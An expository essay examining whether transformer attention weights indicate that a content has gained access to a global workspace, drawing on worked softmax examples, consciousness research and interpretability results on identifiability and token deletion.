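# Attention weights as evidence that a content gained access to a workspace

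## Attention weights and the idea of access

The transformer is the neural-network design behind nearly all of today's large language models, programs that continue a text by predicting what comes next. As a transformer processes a text, it repeatedly mixes information from different places in it, in proportions called attention weights, which researchers can read off. A weight of 0.9 on a word can suggest that the model was attending to that word. Some writers also compare the distribution of weights to a competition that, according to a leading theory of human consciousness, determines which information enters a "global workspace" and so becomes available for thought, speech and action. Whether the weights support that interpretation depends on what they measure and on what it takes for information to become available. Availability in this sense concerns what a system can do with information,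 and whether the system also has experiences is a separate question.

People have read meaning into the transformer's attention weights since it was introduced. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) presented it in *Attention Is All You Need* as a system for machine translation, and mentioned as a side benefit that it might be easier to interpret than its rivals. They had looked at some of its attention patterns, and many seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentence.

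### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token occupies a numbered position. If every word is one token, the sentence "The plates in the cupboard are clean" has seven positions. At each position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that at first encodes little more than the token's identity. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in the language model GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

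Each part computes something and adds the result to the vector it works on, rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own but lets all the layers communicate. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into a score for every possible next token.

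The residual stream's vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so different layers can store different information in different directions of the same space. The vector at "plates" might carry the information that the word is plural, that it is the subject of the sentence and that it names crockery, each of which is a separate content. A claim about access concerns one content, but an attention weight applies to a position and everything the vector there carries.

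### One attention head, step by step

The attention part of a layer has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. When a head updates the third position, "in", it can draw only on "The", "plates" and "in" itself, because language models block out later positions.

The head multiplies the vector at "in" by one matrix to get a query, and the vector at each of the three positions by another matrix to get a key. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key: it multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. A large dot product means a good match. Dividing it by the square root of the length of the key gives the score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Meanwhile a third matrix has produced a value vector at every position,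 and the head's result is the sum of these value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In the compact notation of Vaswani and colleagues, with queries, keys and values stacked into the matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* and with $d_k$ for the length of a key,

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write the same operation out for a single position *i*, which makes the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ visible:

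$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{n\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_n/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad y_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

In the original transformer, each key had 64 numbers, so the divisor was 8. The calculation for "in" below uses invented dot products of 0, 16 and 8.

| Position | Dot product | Score | *e* to the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
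| plates | 16 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| in | 8 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| Total | | | 11.107 | 1.000 |

Without the division by 8, "plates" would take 0.9997 of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues added it because dot products tend to grow with the length of the vectors, and they suspected that very large dot products push the softmax into a region where training has little effect.

In this example, each of the three positions has a value vector of only two numbers, the first of which tracks plurality: (0, 1) for "The", (3, 1) for "plates" and (0, −1) for "in". The weighted sum computed at "in" is (2.00, 0.51), which includes most of the plurality value from "plates". Finally, an output matrix converts the sum into a vector as long as the residual stream vector, and the model adds it to the residual stream at "in", together with the outputs of the other heads.

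Elhage and colleagues conclude from this arithmetic that an attention head performs two completely separable operations. Queries and keys determine where the head reads, while the value and output matrices determine what it takes from there and how it writes the result at the destination. The attention weights record only where the head read.

### Access and the global workspace

The notion of access comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995) separated experience, or what it is like to be in a state, from what he called access-consciousness. A state is access-conscious if it makes a representation of its content poised to serve as a premise in reasoning and to guide action and speech rationally. Block treats these conditions as jointly sufficient, but he does not require speech, because he wants to leave room for chimpanzees. He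 still regards reportability as often the best practical guide. "Poised" means that the content need not be in use at the moment. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, takes Block to mean a disposition to do something in a certain way. In an interview with Neil Manson, Block described the idea more briefly as being "poised for global control", including control of reporting, reasoning and action. Block also treats access as relative to a system. It depends on what a representation does among the parts of the whole, so nothing that goes on inside a single module could amount to access, whereas an attention weight is a quantity inside a single head.

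Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the late 1980s, offers a mechanism for access. Baars and Franklin (2003) describe the brain as a collection of specialised processors, and the workspace as a fleeting memory whose contents are broadcast to many of them. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who developed a neuronal version of the theory, gives the example of a driver who notices the low-fuel light. The car's electronics also register the low fuel, but in present machines, according to Dehaene (2026) in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, one program may have information that the others ignore, whereas a workspace makes it available to the whole system for making decisions. *Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013) puts the workspace's capacity at one to four unrelated items, and describes streams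 of input that settle on a single winner before a broadcast of 100 to 200 milliseconds. Only one brain-wide broadcast can occur at a time, because several would interfere with one another. Dehaene adds that entry is all-or-none, meaning that a signal either ignites lasting activity across the network or dies away. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* notes that the precise meaning of broadcasting remains somewhat unclear in information-theoretic terms.

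A softmax reminds people of access to a workspace because its weights sum to 1, so one position can gain only what others lose. If the score of "plates" rises from 2 to 3, its weight climbs from 0.665 to 0.844, while the weight of "in" falls from 0.245 to 0.114 and that of "The" from 0.090 to 0.042, although neither of their scores has changed. Not every way of computing weights has this property. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) also tried the sigmoid function, which converts each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, on the grounds that in some tasks, such as answering questions about pictures, the weights on different things should not compete. Under a sigmoid, "in" would keep its weight of 0.731 whatever happened to "plates". The exponential in the softmax also magnifies differences in score, so a moderate lead can give one position nearly all the weight.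 What that position supplies then goes into the residual stream, where every later layer can read it, which looks much like broadcast.

Attention resembles competition for a workspace only loosely. A softmax gives every available position some weight, so even the low-weighted positions contribute a little. The competition is also between positions, each of which carries many contents, and there are many competitions at once. The original transformer ran a separate one in each of eight heads per attention layer, for every position it updated. These differences don't refute the comparison, which its defenders can refine, but they make winning one softmax a much smaller event than entering a workspace.

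### Four claims about one sentence

Anyone who moves from "this word got a high weight" to "this content gained access" passes over two further claims on the way. Written out in full, the four are:

- **Weight:** a head gave one position a large share when it updated another.
- **Contribution:** what the head carried from that position makes up much of the head's output.
- **Influence:** a particular content from that position made a difference to later states or to the model's output, so that removing or changing the content would change them.
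- **Access:** that content became available to many processes at once, for report, reasoning and control of action.

In the plates example, the model has read "The plates in the cupboard" and must continue with "are" rather than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cupboard", is singular. The content at issue is that the subject is plural.

Suppose a head updating "cupboard" gives 0.80 of its weight to "The" and 0.15 to "plates". If the value vector is (0.05, 0) for "The" and (3, 1) for "plates", then "The" adds 0.04 to the first number of the output and "plates" adds 0.45, about eleven times as much with less than a fifth of the weight. This kind of mismatch also occurs in real models. In heads that Cunningham and Muça Cirone picked at random from the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token drew a large share of the attention but contributed very little.

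Even if the head carries the plurality of "plates" across in full, so that it dominates the output, the plurality may still have no influence. Information that a layer adds to the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do delete information, by reading it and writing its negative. A later component could cancel the 2.00 with a −2.00 before anything used it, or no later component might read that direction. A second head might also have copied the same plurality to the same place. Deleting either copy might then change nothing, even though the verb depends on the content they share, so a test of one head's contribution can miss the influence of what it carried.

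Suppose finally that the model uses the plurality to write "are". One process has used the content for one purpose, which falls short of access. Block illustrates this gap with blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex deny seeing a line flashed in the blind part of their visual field, yet guess correctly whether it was vertical or horizontal when an experimenter makes them choose. The information affects the answer, but the patient cannot reason from it. Block deliberately defines access so that these guesses do not count, and concedes that he does so partly for convenience, since access comes in degrees and kinds. He also imagines a patient who could prompt himself at will and would then know that there was a line. The content would be accessible to that patient because he could use it more freely.

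In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) built a readout that lists the words an internal state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. They argue that the contents it picks out, which they call the J-space, behave much like those of a workspace. In one trial, Anthropic's model Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the task was to predict that word, Claude produced "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When Claude was instead asked which part of speech would come next, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the same passage. The grammatical information had guided the prediction without its label entering the J-space. The readout is approximate, and a missing word is weak evidence that a content is absent, but here the readout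 did find the label when the question called for it.

The cases above show that a high attention weight does not guarantee influence or access. It could still be good evidence for either claim, provided that high weights are more common where the claim is true than where it is false. A large share for "plates" would be strong evidence that its plurality had an influence if heads rarely gave such shares to positions whose contents made no difference. But if a first token draws a large share in almost any text, that share is nearly worthless as evidence. Access is harder to infer because nobody has yet worked out what admits a content to the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues found that the question put to the model affects which information enters the J-space, and they suspect some analogue of attentional selection, but they have not identified the mechanism. If attention heads do the selecting,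 some of their weights may be traces of it, but if the feed-forward networks do, a content could gain access without any attention weight indicating it.

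## How workspace theories connect attention with access

According to global workspace theory, attention chooses what enters the workspace. This is the main reason to expect a transformer's attention weights to carry information about access. Written out in steps, the inference from weights to access is:

1. Contents compete for a workspace of limited capacity, and attention settles which of them enter.
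2. The workspace makes whatever enters it available to many processes, for report, reasoning and control of action, and such availability is access.
3. The softmax in an attention head is a competition of this kind, and the attention weight records the result.
4. So a content at a position with a high attention weight has gained access.

The claims about competition and broadcast come from psychology and neuroscience. Baars and Dehaene developed their theories for brains, so the claim about the softmax needs its own support. The conclusion also depends on whether attention is enough for a content to enter the workspace. If entry also requires something else, a content can win the competition and still not enter.

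Writers on AI tend to assert parts of this inference but stop short of the conclusion. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues come fairly close in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*. They hold that access depends on selection by attention more tightly than experience does, and they recommend studying attention partly because researchers can inspect it and intervene on it in AI systems. But they don't propose inferring access from the weights. Their test would look for an internal variable with which a system models its own attention, disturb that variable, and check whether the system's priorities and its reports about itself shift in predictable ways.

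Ororbia and Kelly (2023) point out in *A Neuro-mimetic Realization of the Common Model of Cognition* that "attention layer" was just a name for a useful mechanism, and that the softmax formula also describes retrieval from a modern Hopfield network, a model of associative memory. The network compares a probe with every stored pattern, turns the similarities into weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted sum of the patterns. On this description, a high weight means that a stored pattern matched the probe well. The result goes back to whatever supplied the probe, just as an attention head delivers its output only to the position whose query it used. Any broadcast must come later, when other components read the residual stream at that position.

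### Winning entry to the workspace

*Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen, 2023) describes the role of attention in the standard account. An attention mechanism determines which specialist modules, such as those for vision, sound or memory, are relevant at the moment, based on the salience of their signals, the task and the system's prior state. The modules compete through this mechanism, and the winners send their information into the workspace for broadcast. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) similarly interprets attentional control as the policy for admitting relevant information and excluding the rest. In this account, working memory keeps the information in the workspace and manipulates it.

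According to *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), Baars thought that signals from different modules might have different levels of activation, and that modules could raise a signal's activation by supporting it together. High activation alone didn't give a signal a stable place in the workspace. The modules that received the broadcast also had to respond with positive feedback. Baars meant this requirement to explain why people stop noticing a signal once they get used to it, because the signal no longer gives the receiving modules new information. A softmax has no counterpart to this feedback, since a head computes its weights before any later component can use the result.

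In the neuronal version of the theory, ignition marks a content's entry into the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe ignition as a sudden change about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus. Activity in the prefrontal cortex and many connected areas becomes sustained and self-amplifying, and it also strengthens activity in the circuits that first extracted the information. A subliminal stimulus, one too weak or brief for the person to see, produces only a brief wave of activity in specialised circuits. When a stimulus is exactly at the threshold, ignition occurs on some trials but not others, so the responses form two clusters.

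The attentional blink illustrates both competition and ignition. When two targets appear in quick succession, a person who attends to the first often misses the second. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux simulated this in 2003 with a network in which the first target could prevent the second from igniting. Huang and Wang (2026) recount in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* that the model predicted people would tend either to miss the second target or to see it clearly, and that human visibility ratings did have two peaks.

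A softmax changes more gradually than this. With two positions, a position gets a weight of 0.27 if its score is 1 below the other's, 0.50 if the scores are equal, and 0.73 if its score is 1 above. Training could stretch the scores until the change became abrupt, but the rest of ignition would still be missing, because a single softmax has no mechanism for the winner to amplify or sustain itself. Many successive layers might provide one. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the depth of a transformer could mimic the way the human workspace develops over time.

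They judge that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated" in a language model, although later analyses by Gurnee and colleagues found that when evidence is ambiguous, the later layers represent one possibility in an all-or-none way. They think the decisive experiment would present an image at increasing contrast and check whether its content appears in the J-space at a threshold while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. This experiment would measure contents and their strength, so it would not require examining attention weights.

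Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that coherent action or efficient information processing requires ignition, a particular kind of nonlinear activation. If they are right, a system without ignition could still have access, but researchers would lose a relatively clear sign of when a content had entered the workspace.

### Attention to things that people do not see

Experiments on people bear directly on whether attention is enough for access. In *Attention without awareness in blindsight* (1999), Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Lawrence Weiskrantz studied GY, a man with blindsight. Cues indicated where a target was likely to appear, a standard way of directing spatial attention. Attention helped GY process targets at the cued location, although he was not aware of them. Cues inside his blind field also worked, and could even direct his attention somewhere other than where they appeared.

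Lionel Naccache, Elise Blandin and Dehaene (2002) found a related effect in people with normal vision. Volunteers compared target numbers with a fixed standard, and an invisible masked number appeared shortly before each target. Such a hidden number can prime the response, for instance by speeding it up when both numbers call for the same answer. In three experiments, priming occurred only if people were attending to the time window in which the two numbers appeared. Attention therefore changed the hidden number's effect without making the number visible. Dehaene takes this as evidence that unconscious processing need not be automatic or independent of attention.

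In 2006, Dehaene and colleagues classified such cases by the strength of the stimulus and by whether it receives top-down attention, the kind directed by a person's goals.

| Stimulus | No top-down attention | Top-down attention |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or interrupted | Subliminal: very little activation and little or no priming | Subliminal: activation can reach the level of meaning, with short-lived priming |
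| Sufficiently strong | Preconscious: intense activation, but only in sensory and motor processors, with priming at several levels | Conscious: lasting activation across a wide network, and the person can report the content |

A subliminal stimulus can receive attention and affect a person's response even though the person can't report it, so attention does not guarantee access. A preconscious stimulus has considerable effects without attention and would become reportable if attention turned to it. An earlier word that no attention head is currently reading may be in a somewhat similar position, because a later head could still read it. Baars also described people who hear two conversations at once but follow only one. Words in the other conversation can influence how they interpret an ambiguous word, such as "bank", in the one they are following.

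Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya argued in *Attention and consciousness* (2007) that top-down attention and consciousness are distinct processes, and that each can occur without the other. People can attend to objects they can't see. They can also become conscious of the gist of a scene while giving it almost no top-down attention.

Dehaene accepts that attention can occur without consciousness but denies that consciousness can occur without attention. He relies on a 2012 review by Cohen, Cavanagh and colleagues, who found no laboratory stimulus whose conscious perception was unaffected by tasks that occupy top-down attention. For example, people who concentrate on tracking moving dots fail to notice an image, and Dehaene suspects that those who do notice it have briefly switched away from the dots. Part of this dispute is about experience, since Victor Lamme, Block and others suggest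 that people may experience preconscious contents that they can't report. The case that attention is necessary is stronger for access than for experience, because access includes availability for report.

Dehaene concludes that attention is necessary but not sufficient for conscious access. He describes a pyramid of selection processes in the brain, where only the last controls entry to the workspace. A process lower in the pyramid could select a content that never enters, so anyone who compares an attention head with attention in this theory has to show that the head makes the final selection.

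If attention is necessary but not sufficient for access, its absence is much stronger evidence against access than its presence is for it. Suppose that every content that gains access has received attention, and that half of the contents that never gain access have received it too. Finding that a content received attention then only doubles the odds that it gained access, whereas finding that it received none rules access out. In a transformer, ruling access out this way would require knowing that no head had passed the content on, which a low weight in one head does not establish.

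### Workspaces that engineers have designed

Some neural networks contain a workspace by design, so their builders can say what competes for entry and where. Goyal and colleagues introduced such a workspace in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021). As Huang and Wang describe it, the design gives a transformer a few shared memory slots. Representations at different positions compete to write to the slots, and every position then reads the selected information to update its own state. A position that loses the competition still has its own state, so a low weight in the competition would show only that its information was not shared much, not that the network had lost it. The evidence for the design was improved performance on visual reasoning tasks.

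In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (2020), VanRullen and Kanai propose connecting separately trained networks, such as one for vision and one for language. Whole modules compete for attention, and when one is selected, the system copies its activation vector into the workspace and immediately passes it on to all the others. Selection is sufficient for broadcast because the designers specified that it would be, so they do not have to infer broadcast from an attention weight. Devillers and colleagues later trained a workspace between frozen vision and language networks and showed that it reduced the number of matched image–text examples needed to translate between the two. This result leaves open whether a large attention weight signals access.

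A gate can work without a softmax. In the Conscious Turing Machine, which Lenore and Manuel Blum set out in 2022, many specialised processors each submit a short message with a stated importance. The messages compete in successive pairwise contests until one winner enters a short-term memory that holds one message at a time, and the machine broadcasts it to every processor. The model's rules guarantee that the final winner is broadcast, but winning an earlier contest does not guarantee broadcast, much as in Dehaene's pyramid.

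Juliani and colleagues argued in 2022 that the Perceiver, a general-purpose variant of the transformer developed by other researchers, functions as a workspace. Its attention mechanisms select data from input modules, change the contents of a shared central workspace, and pass data back out, so contents enter the workspace through attention. According to Ororbia and Kelly, Juliani and colleagues tested the Perceiver on tasks of working memory and selective attention, and found that removing any single component made it fail some of them. Their case rested on these tests rather than on the size of the attention weights. The results show that the components matter to the tasks, but not which contents became available to which processes on a particular trial.

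Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues came closer to studying the weights in 2024, when they presented an embodied agent that navigates three-dimensional environments by sight and sound, with a workspace between its senses and its actions. They compared it with a standard recurrent network and found that the workspace helped most when working memory was small. They also examined the workspace's attention patterns and concluded that task complexity and regularisation, a way of discouraging overfitting in training, were essential for meaningful patterns to develop. However, a meaningful attention pattern does not show that several processes used what was selected.

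In 2026, Fountas, Wieser and colleagues added what they call a Global Key-Value Workspace to pretrained language models. Components of the key-value cache, which stores keys and values from earlier positions, compete to enter the workspace. Huang and Wang report that the method selects some components, writes them to the workspace and broadcasts the result back to all of them. Reasoning improved, and much of the gain remained when the method selected fewer components, which took less computation. But unless the workspace replaces all of the model's ordinary attention connections, a component that fails to enter it can still influence the output through those connections.

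Much of the appeal of such designs is their efficiency. *MANAR* (2026) describes a workspace layer that can replace standard multi-head attention and reports speedups of up to 14.8 times and memory reductions of up to 9.3 times. Gains like these give engineers a reason to build a bottleneck, regardless of how it relates to access.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a more explicit gate for language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with stores of perceptions, beliefs and plans written in ordinary sentences. In their imagined design, a "competition function" periodically picks 50 items, and only these can enter the central workspace. The ten most salient perceptions are always picked. The other 40 items are beliefs, desires and plans, chosen for their importance, recency and relevance to the current situation.

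Such a list would be much easier to interpret than a set of attention weights. Each item is a sentence, so an investigator knows which content was selected, and the cut-off is sharp. A belief ranked forty-first is left out entirely, whereas under softmax a position that scores slightly below the top one still contributes almost as much. But selection gives an item only a chance of entering the workspace, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat maintenance, manipulation and broadcast as separate requirements. The language model inside the agent has attention weights of its own, but their argument does not use them.

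### What a workspace requires besides selection

Attention is also only one item on the lists that researchers use to decide whether an AI system has a workspace. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) lists several requirements. The system needs specialised modules that can work in parallel, and a workspace of limited capacity with a mechanism that selects what enters. The workspace must make its information available to all the modules. Its current state must also be able to guide attention, so that the system can consult one module after another during a complex task.

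Butlin and colleagues argue that a workspace needs attention because of its bottleneck. If the workspace can hold less than the modules can collectively supply, a mechanism must select what enters it. They contrast this arrangement with the pairwise interactions of transformers. A softmax doesn't create such a bottleneck by itself, since it excludes no position and many heads run in parallel.

Other lists divide the requirements differently. Juliani and colleagues require a central module that can deal with a changing set of modules, attend to them selectively, and both maintain and manipulate information over time. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* sets out six markers, including coordinated selection, limited capacity, global availability and persistence with controlled updating. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini drop the requirement of a small capacity, arguing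 that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would not lose consciousness as a result. The lists differ on capacity and on how many modules a broadcast must reach, but all of them require more than selection, and a high attention weight could at best be evidence that selection had occurred.

### A gate with no way round it

The inference from weight to access should be strongest where a single gate is the only entrance to a workspace. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built a small language model, AFGW, that comes close to this condition. It answers questions about small worlds of objects, people and places. One module receives only records of who holds which object, and another receives only records of where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the location module needs the holder's name from the other module, and the workspace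 is the only route between them.

The model works through four rounds for each word of its answer. In each round, every module writes a packet of information, and a softmax divides the weight among the four modules' packets and an empty option. The broadcast for the next round is the weighted sum

$$b^{r+1}=\sum_e \pi_e^r\,p_e^r$$

where $p_e^r$ is the packet from module *e* in round *r* and $\pi_e^r$ is its weight. All the modules receive the same broadcast. The part of the network that produces words has no direct connection to the workspace, so a broadcast content can affect the answer only through what some module does with it.

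In this design, a very low weight is evidence against access. If the packet naming the football's holder got no weight in any round, the location module could not receive the name. Similarly, He and Wu prove that when the workspace is switched off, the answer can depend only on the question and the answering module's own records. The four main models correctly answered 98% of new questions that required both kinds of record, and switching off the workspace lowered their accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points.

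To test whether the location module used what it received, He and Wu replaced a packet with one from another world. In the original world, Jeff has the football in the room, and Bill is at the hospital. In the other, Bill has the football in the kitchen. If the location module took the name "Bill" from the new packet and looked him up in its own records, it should answer "hospital", which is wrong in both worlds. The models gave the answer predicted by this kind of combination in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without the replacement. In a variant with three receiving modules, replacing one packet led all three to give their own appropriate new answers in 84% of cases. An effect on all three modules is much closer to access than an effect on only one.

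The broadcast also changed the attention weights. After the replacement, the location module's final read moved from Jeff's record to Bill's, and the weight on the newly relevant record rose from 0.01 to between 0.52 and 0.63. When He and Wu restored only the module's original queries and left the new packet in place, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. The broadcast content had already gained access when it directed attention to a record in the receiver's own memory, whereas the inference from weights to access assumes that attention comes first and lets a content in. The high weight on Bill's record was therefore evidence mainly about access to the name "Bill" in the earlier broadcast.

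The size of the weight at the gate mattered less than one would expect if packets competed for access. In four other models that He and Wu tested, every packet, and the empty option, always had a weight of one fifth. No packet won any round, but contents still reached the modules that needed them and the models used them, so a high weight was not necessary for use. A weight well above zero shows that a packet had a route into the workspace, but a rise from 0.2 to 0.8 need not mean that its content went from unavailable to available.

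Entering the workspace also did not guarantee that a packet would be used. He and Wu trained two models with a similar competitive broadcast, but let one module read all the records and let the output stage read the workspace. These models answered every new question correctly, but their modules barely used the broadcast. When He and Wu set everything the modules received from the broadcast to zero, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct. When they substituted a broadcast from another input, none of the 2,048 answers changed.

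Another pair of models differed only in their training data. In one, the receiving module combined the message with its own records, while in the other it just passed on an answer that the sender had computed. Both models depended on the workspace. In either model, a weight at the gate would indicate that the message got through, but it would still take an experiment to find out what the receiver did with it.

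A low attention weight is harder to interpret when information has even one other route. He and Wu gave two models a second connection between the memory readers and trained them with the workspace switched off half the time. When the workspace was switched off after training, the models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers, because the second connection could carry the information. The models still used the workspace, however. Replacing a packet there changed 76 and 134 answers to the ones predicted by combining the two worlds, compared with 3 and 2 when the replacement was noise of matching size.

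A standard transformer has far more than two routes. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, or 9,216 in all, and a content that gets little weight in one head can arrive through another head or through a third position. A low weight in one head is therefore weak evidence that the content failed to arrive. A high weight is also weaker evidence of access than it would be if the head were the only entrance. The head writes to the residual stream, and Dehaene and Naccache note that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer, so the content may land outside it. A researcher would have to show that blocking a head keeps a content out before treating that head as the content's gate.

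## What the mathematics of attention lets a weight show

Some of what an attention weight can show follows from the formula alone, whatever the model has learned. If a head gives a position a weight of 0.6 and the value there rises by 1, the head's output rises by exactly 0.6, as long as the weights stay the same. A weight therefore measures exactly how much one head's output depends on one value vector. It is a weaker guide to the influence of a content, because the value vector may carry other things too, and because changing the text usually changes the weights.

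### Different weights, same output

Suppose that three positions have the values 1, 2 and 3, each a single number. The weights (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) give an output of 2, and so do the weights (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). The middle position's weight is 0.02 in the first case and 0.98 in the second, but later layers receive the same number from the head either way, so they cannot respond to the difference.

This is possible because the three weights have to meet only two conditions, summing to 1 and producing the right output. Longer value vectors add one condition for each extra number, but longer texts add weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that once the number of positions exceeds the length of the value vectors by more than 1, infinitely many sets of weights will generally give the same output. The proof uses a direction in which the weights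 can move without changing the output or the sum, such as (1, −2, 1) in the example. Because every weight starts above 0, the weights can move at least a small step in that direction before any turns negative.

The main model they studied was BERT, a transformer from 2018 that reads text in both directions. Its heads have value vectors of 64 numbers, so the result applies to texts of 66 tokens or more. A text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 independent directions in which the weights can move. The alternative weights can also differ greatly from the originals. *Introduction to Coresets* (2019) sets out a theorem of Carathéodory, by which any weighted average of points in 64 dimensions is also a weighted average of at most 65 of them. On a text of 512 tokens, some set of weights would therefore produce the same output with at least 447 positions at zero.

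But how much a weight can change without changing the output depends on the values. If the values are 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) give an output of 2.97. Any other weights with that output must give the third position between 0.970 and 0.985, because no weighted average of 1 and 2 can exceed 2. A weight close to 1 is well determined if no weighted average of the other positions' values comes near the value at its own position. Brunner and colleagues acknowledge that when one position has all the weight, there may be no other weights that give the same output.

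A head also cannot produce every set of weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that the proof covers only how a head averages the values, not how queries and keys generate the weights. If keys have 64 numbers, the table of scores for a whole text can have at most 64 independent rows. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small classifier of film reviews and randomly constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each review in a sample of reviews 66 to 128 tokens long. All of the alternatives required a table with more independent rows than the head could produce. This makes the weights "more identifiable" than the original proof suggested, but a random sample can't rule out rarer alternatives that the head could produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider ordinary weights too prone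 to being non-unique to interpret. Shorter keys restrict the alternatives further, and they did not reduce these classifiers' accuracy, which was 88% on the film reviews with keys of a single number and 80% with keys of 64.

Training may also narrow the choice. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes a toy task that several attention patterns would fit equally well. Training consistently arrived at the sparse solution, in which different heads attend to separate sets of positions. To find out how much freedom remains in models trained on real tasks, researchers have searched such models for alternative weights.

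### What effective attention removes

Brunner and colleagues also proposed a way to remove the part of the weights that doesn't affect a head's output. All the changes to the weights that leave the output the same form a null space. *Effective attention* is what remains of the weights after subtracting their projection onto this space, which is the closest match to them within it. With the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) have the same effective attention, (1/7, 2/7, 3/7). Its entries need not sum to 1, and some can be negative.

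In BERT, effective attention was identical to the raw weights for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and its correlation with them fell as texts grew to 128 tokens. The middle layers give a lot of raw weight to a marker that separates two passages of text. This peak disappeared in effective attention, which means that it had no effect on the heads' outputs.

Effective attention, however, depends only on the values and the head's output, so any two sets of weights that produce the same output have the same effective attention. It is therefore not a corrected record of which position received the most weight. In the small example, it ranks the third position first even when that position's actual weight is zero.

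Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, tried to make the result easier to interpret by also requiring the entries to sum to 1. Their version, *efficient attention*, turns both sets of weights in the example into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so again no entry stands out as the largest. They argue that it is always a proper probability distribution and that it answers the formal case against attention as explanation. But their proof that no entry can be negative is mistaken, since the formula turns the weights (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) into about (−0.15, 0.33, 0.82). They are more persuasive when they argue that non-uniqueness can be harmless. A film review may contain several passages that would each justify calling it favourable, so different weights can lead to the same verdict as long as one of those passages gets a high weight.

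Because different attention weights can produce the same output, a position may receive a large weight without making a difference to anything later. We can still infer from a weight of zero that the position's value did not influence the output. If the weights are (0.5, 0, 0.5), the middle value could change from 2 to 10 and the output would still be 2, as long as the weights stayed the same.

### Removing the winner

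Deleting a position differs from changing its value, because the remaining weights grow to fill the gap. Engineers need to know the effect of deletion when they save memory by discarding entries from the key-value cache. *DropKV* (2026) gives an exact formula. If a head's output is $a$ and position $j$ has weight $p_j$ and value $v_j$, removing it changes the output by

$$\Delta=\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\,(a-v_j)$$

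If three positions have the values 1, 2 and 3 and the attention weights 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, the output is 2. Removing the middle position changes nothing, although it had 98% of the weight, because the other two positions also average to 2. With the weights 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, removing the first position raises the output from 2 to 2.96. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) concludes from the same calculation that a token matters only if it receives non-negligible attention and its value differs meaningfully from the current output.

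In the first case, the middle position supplied 1.96 of the output of 2, so its contribution was large even though its deletion effect was zero. *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) notes that these two quantities can rank tokens differently, and that the analysis covers only one head, before any later effects. The deletion effect is more relevant to a claim about influence, and a high weight does not guarantee that deleting a position would change the output.

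A low weight is more informative here, because it is good evidence that a single position had little influence through a head. Removing a position with a weight of 0.01 shifts the head's output by only about 0.01 times the distance between that output and the position's value, which hardly matters to the head unless the value is extreme. Low weights are poor evidence about a large group of positions, however, because many small weights can add up. *MomentKV* (2026) measured the effect of discarding the tokens that had received little attention in LLaMA-3-8B, using a standard method. The output of attention shifted by more than 20% on average, mainly because the discarded values jointly pointed in a very different direction from the remaining ones.

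### What a head looks for and what it copies

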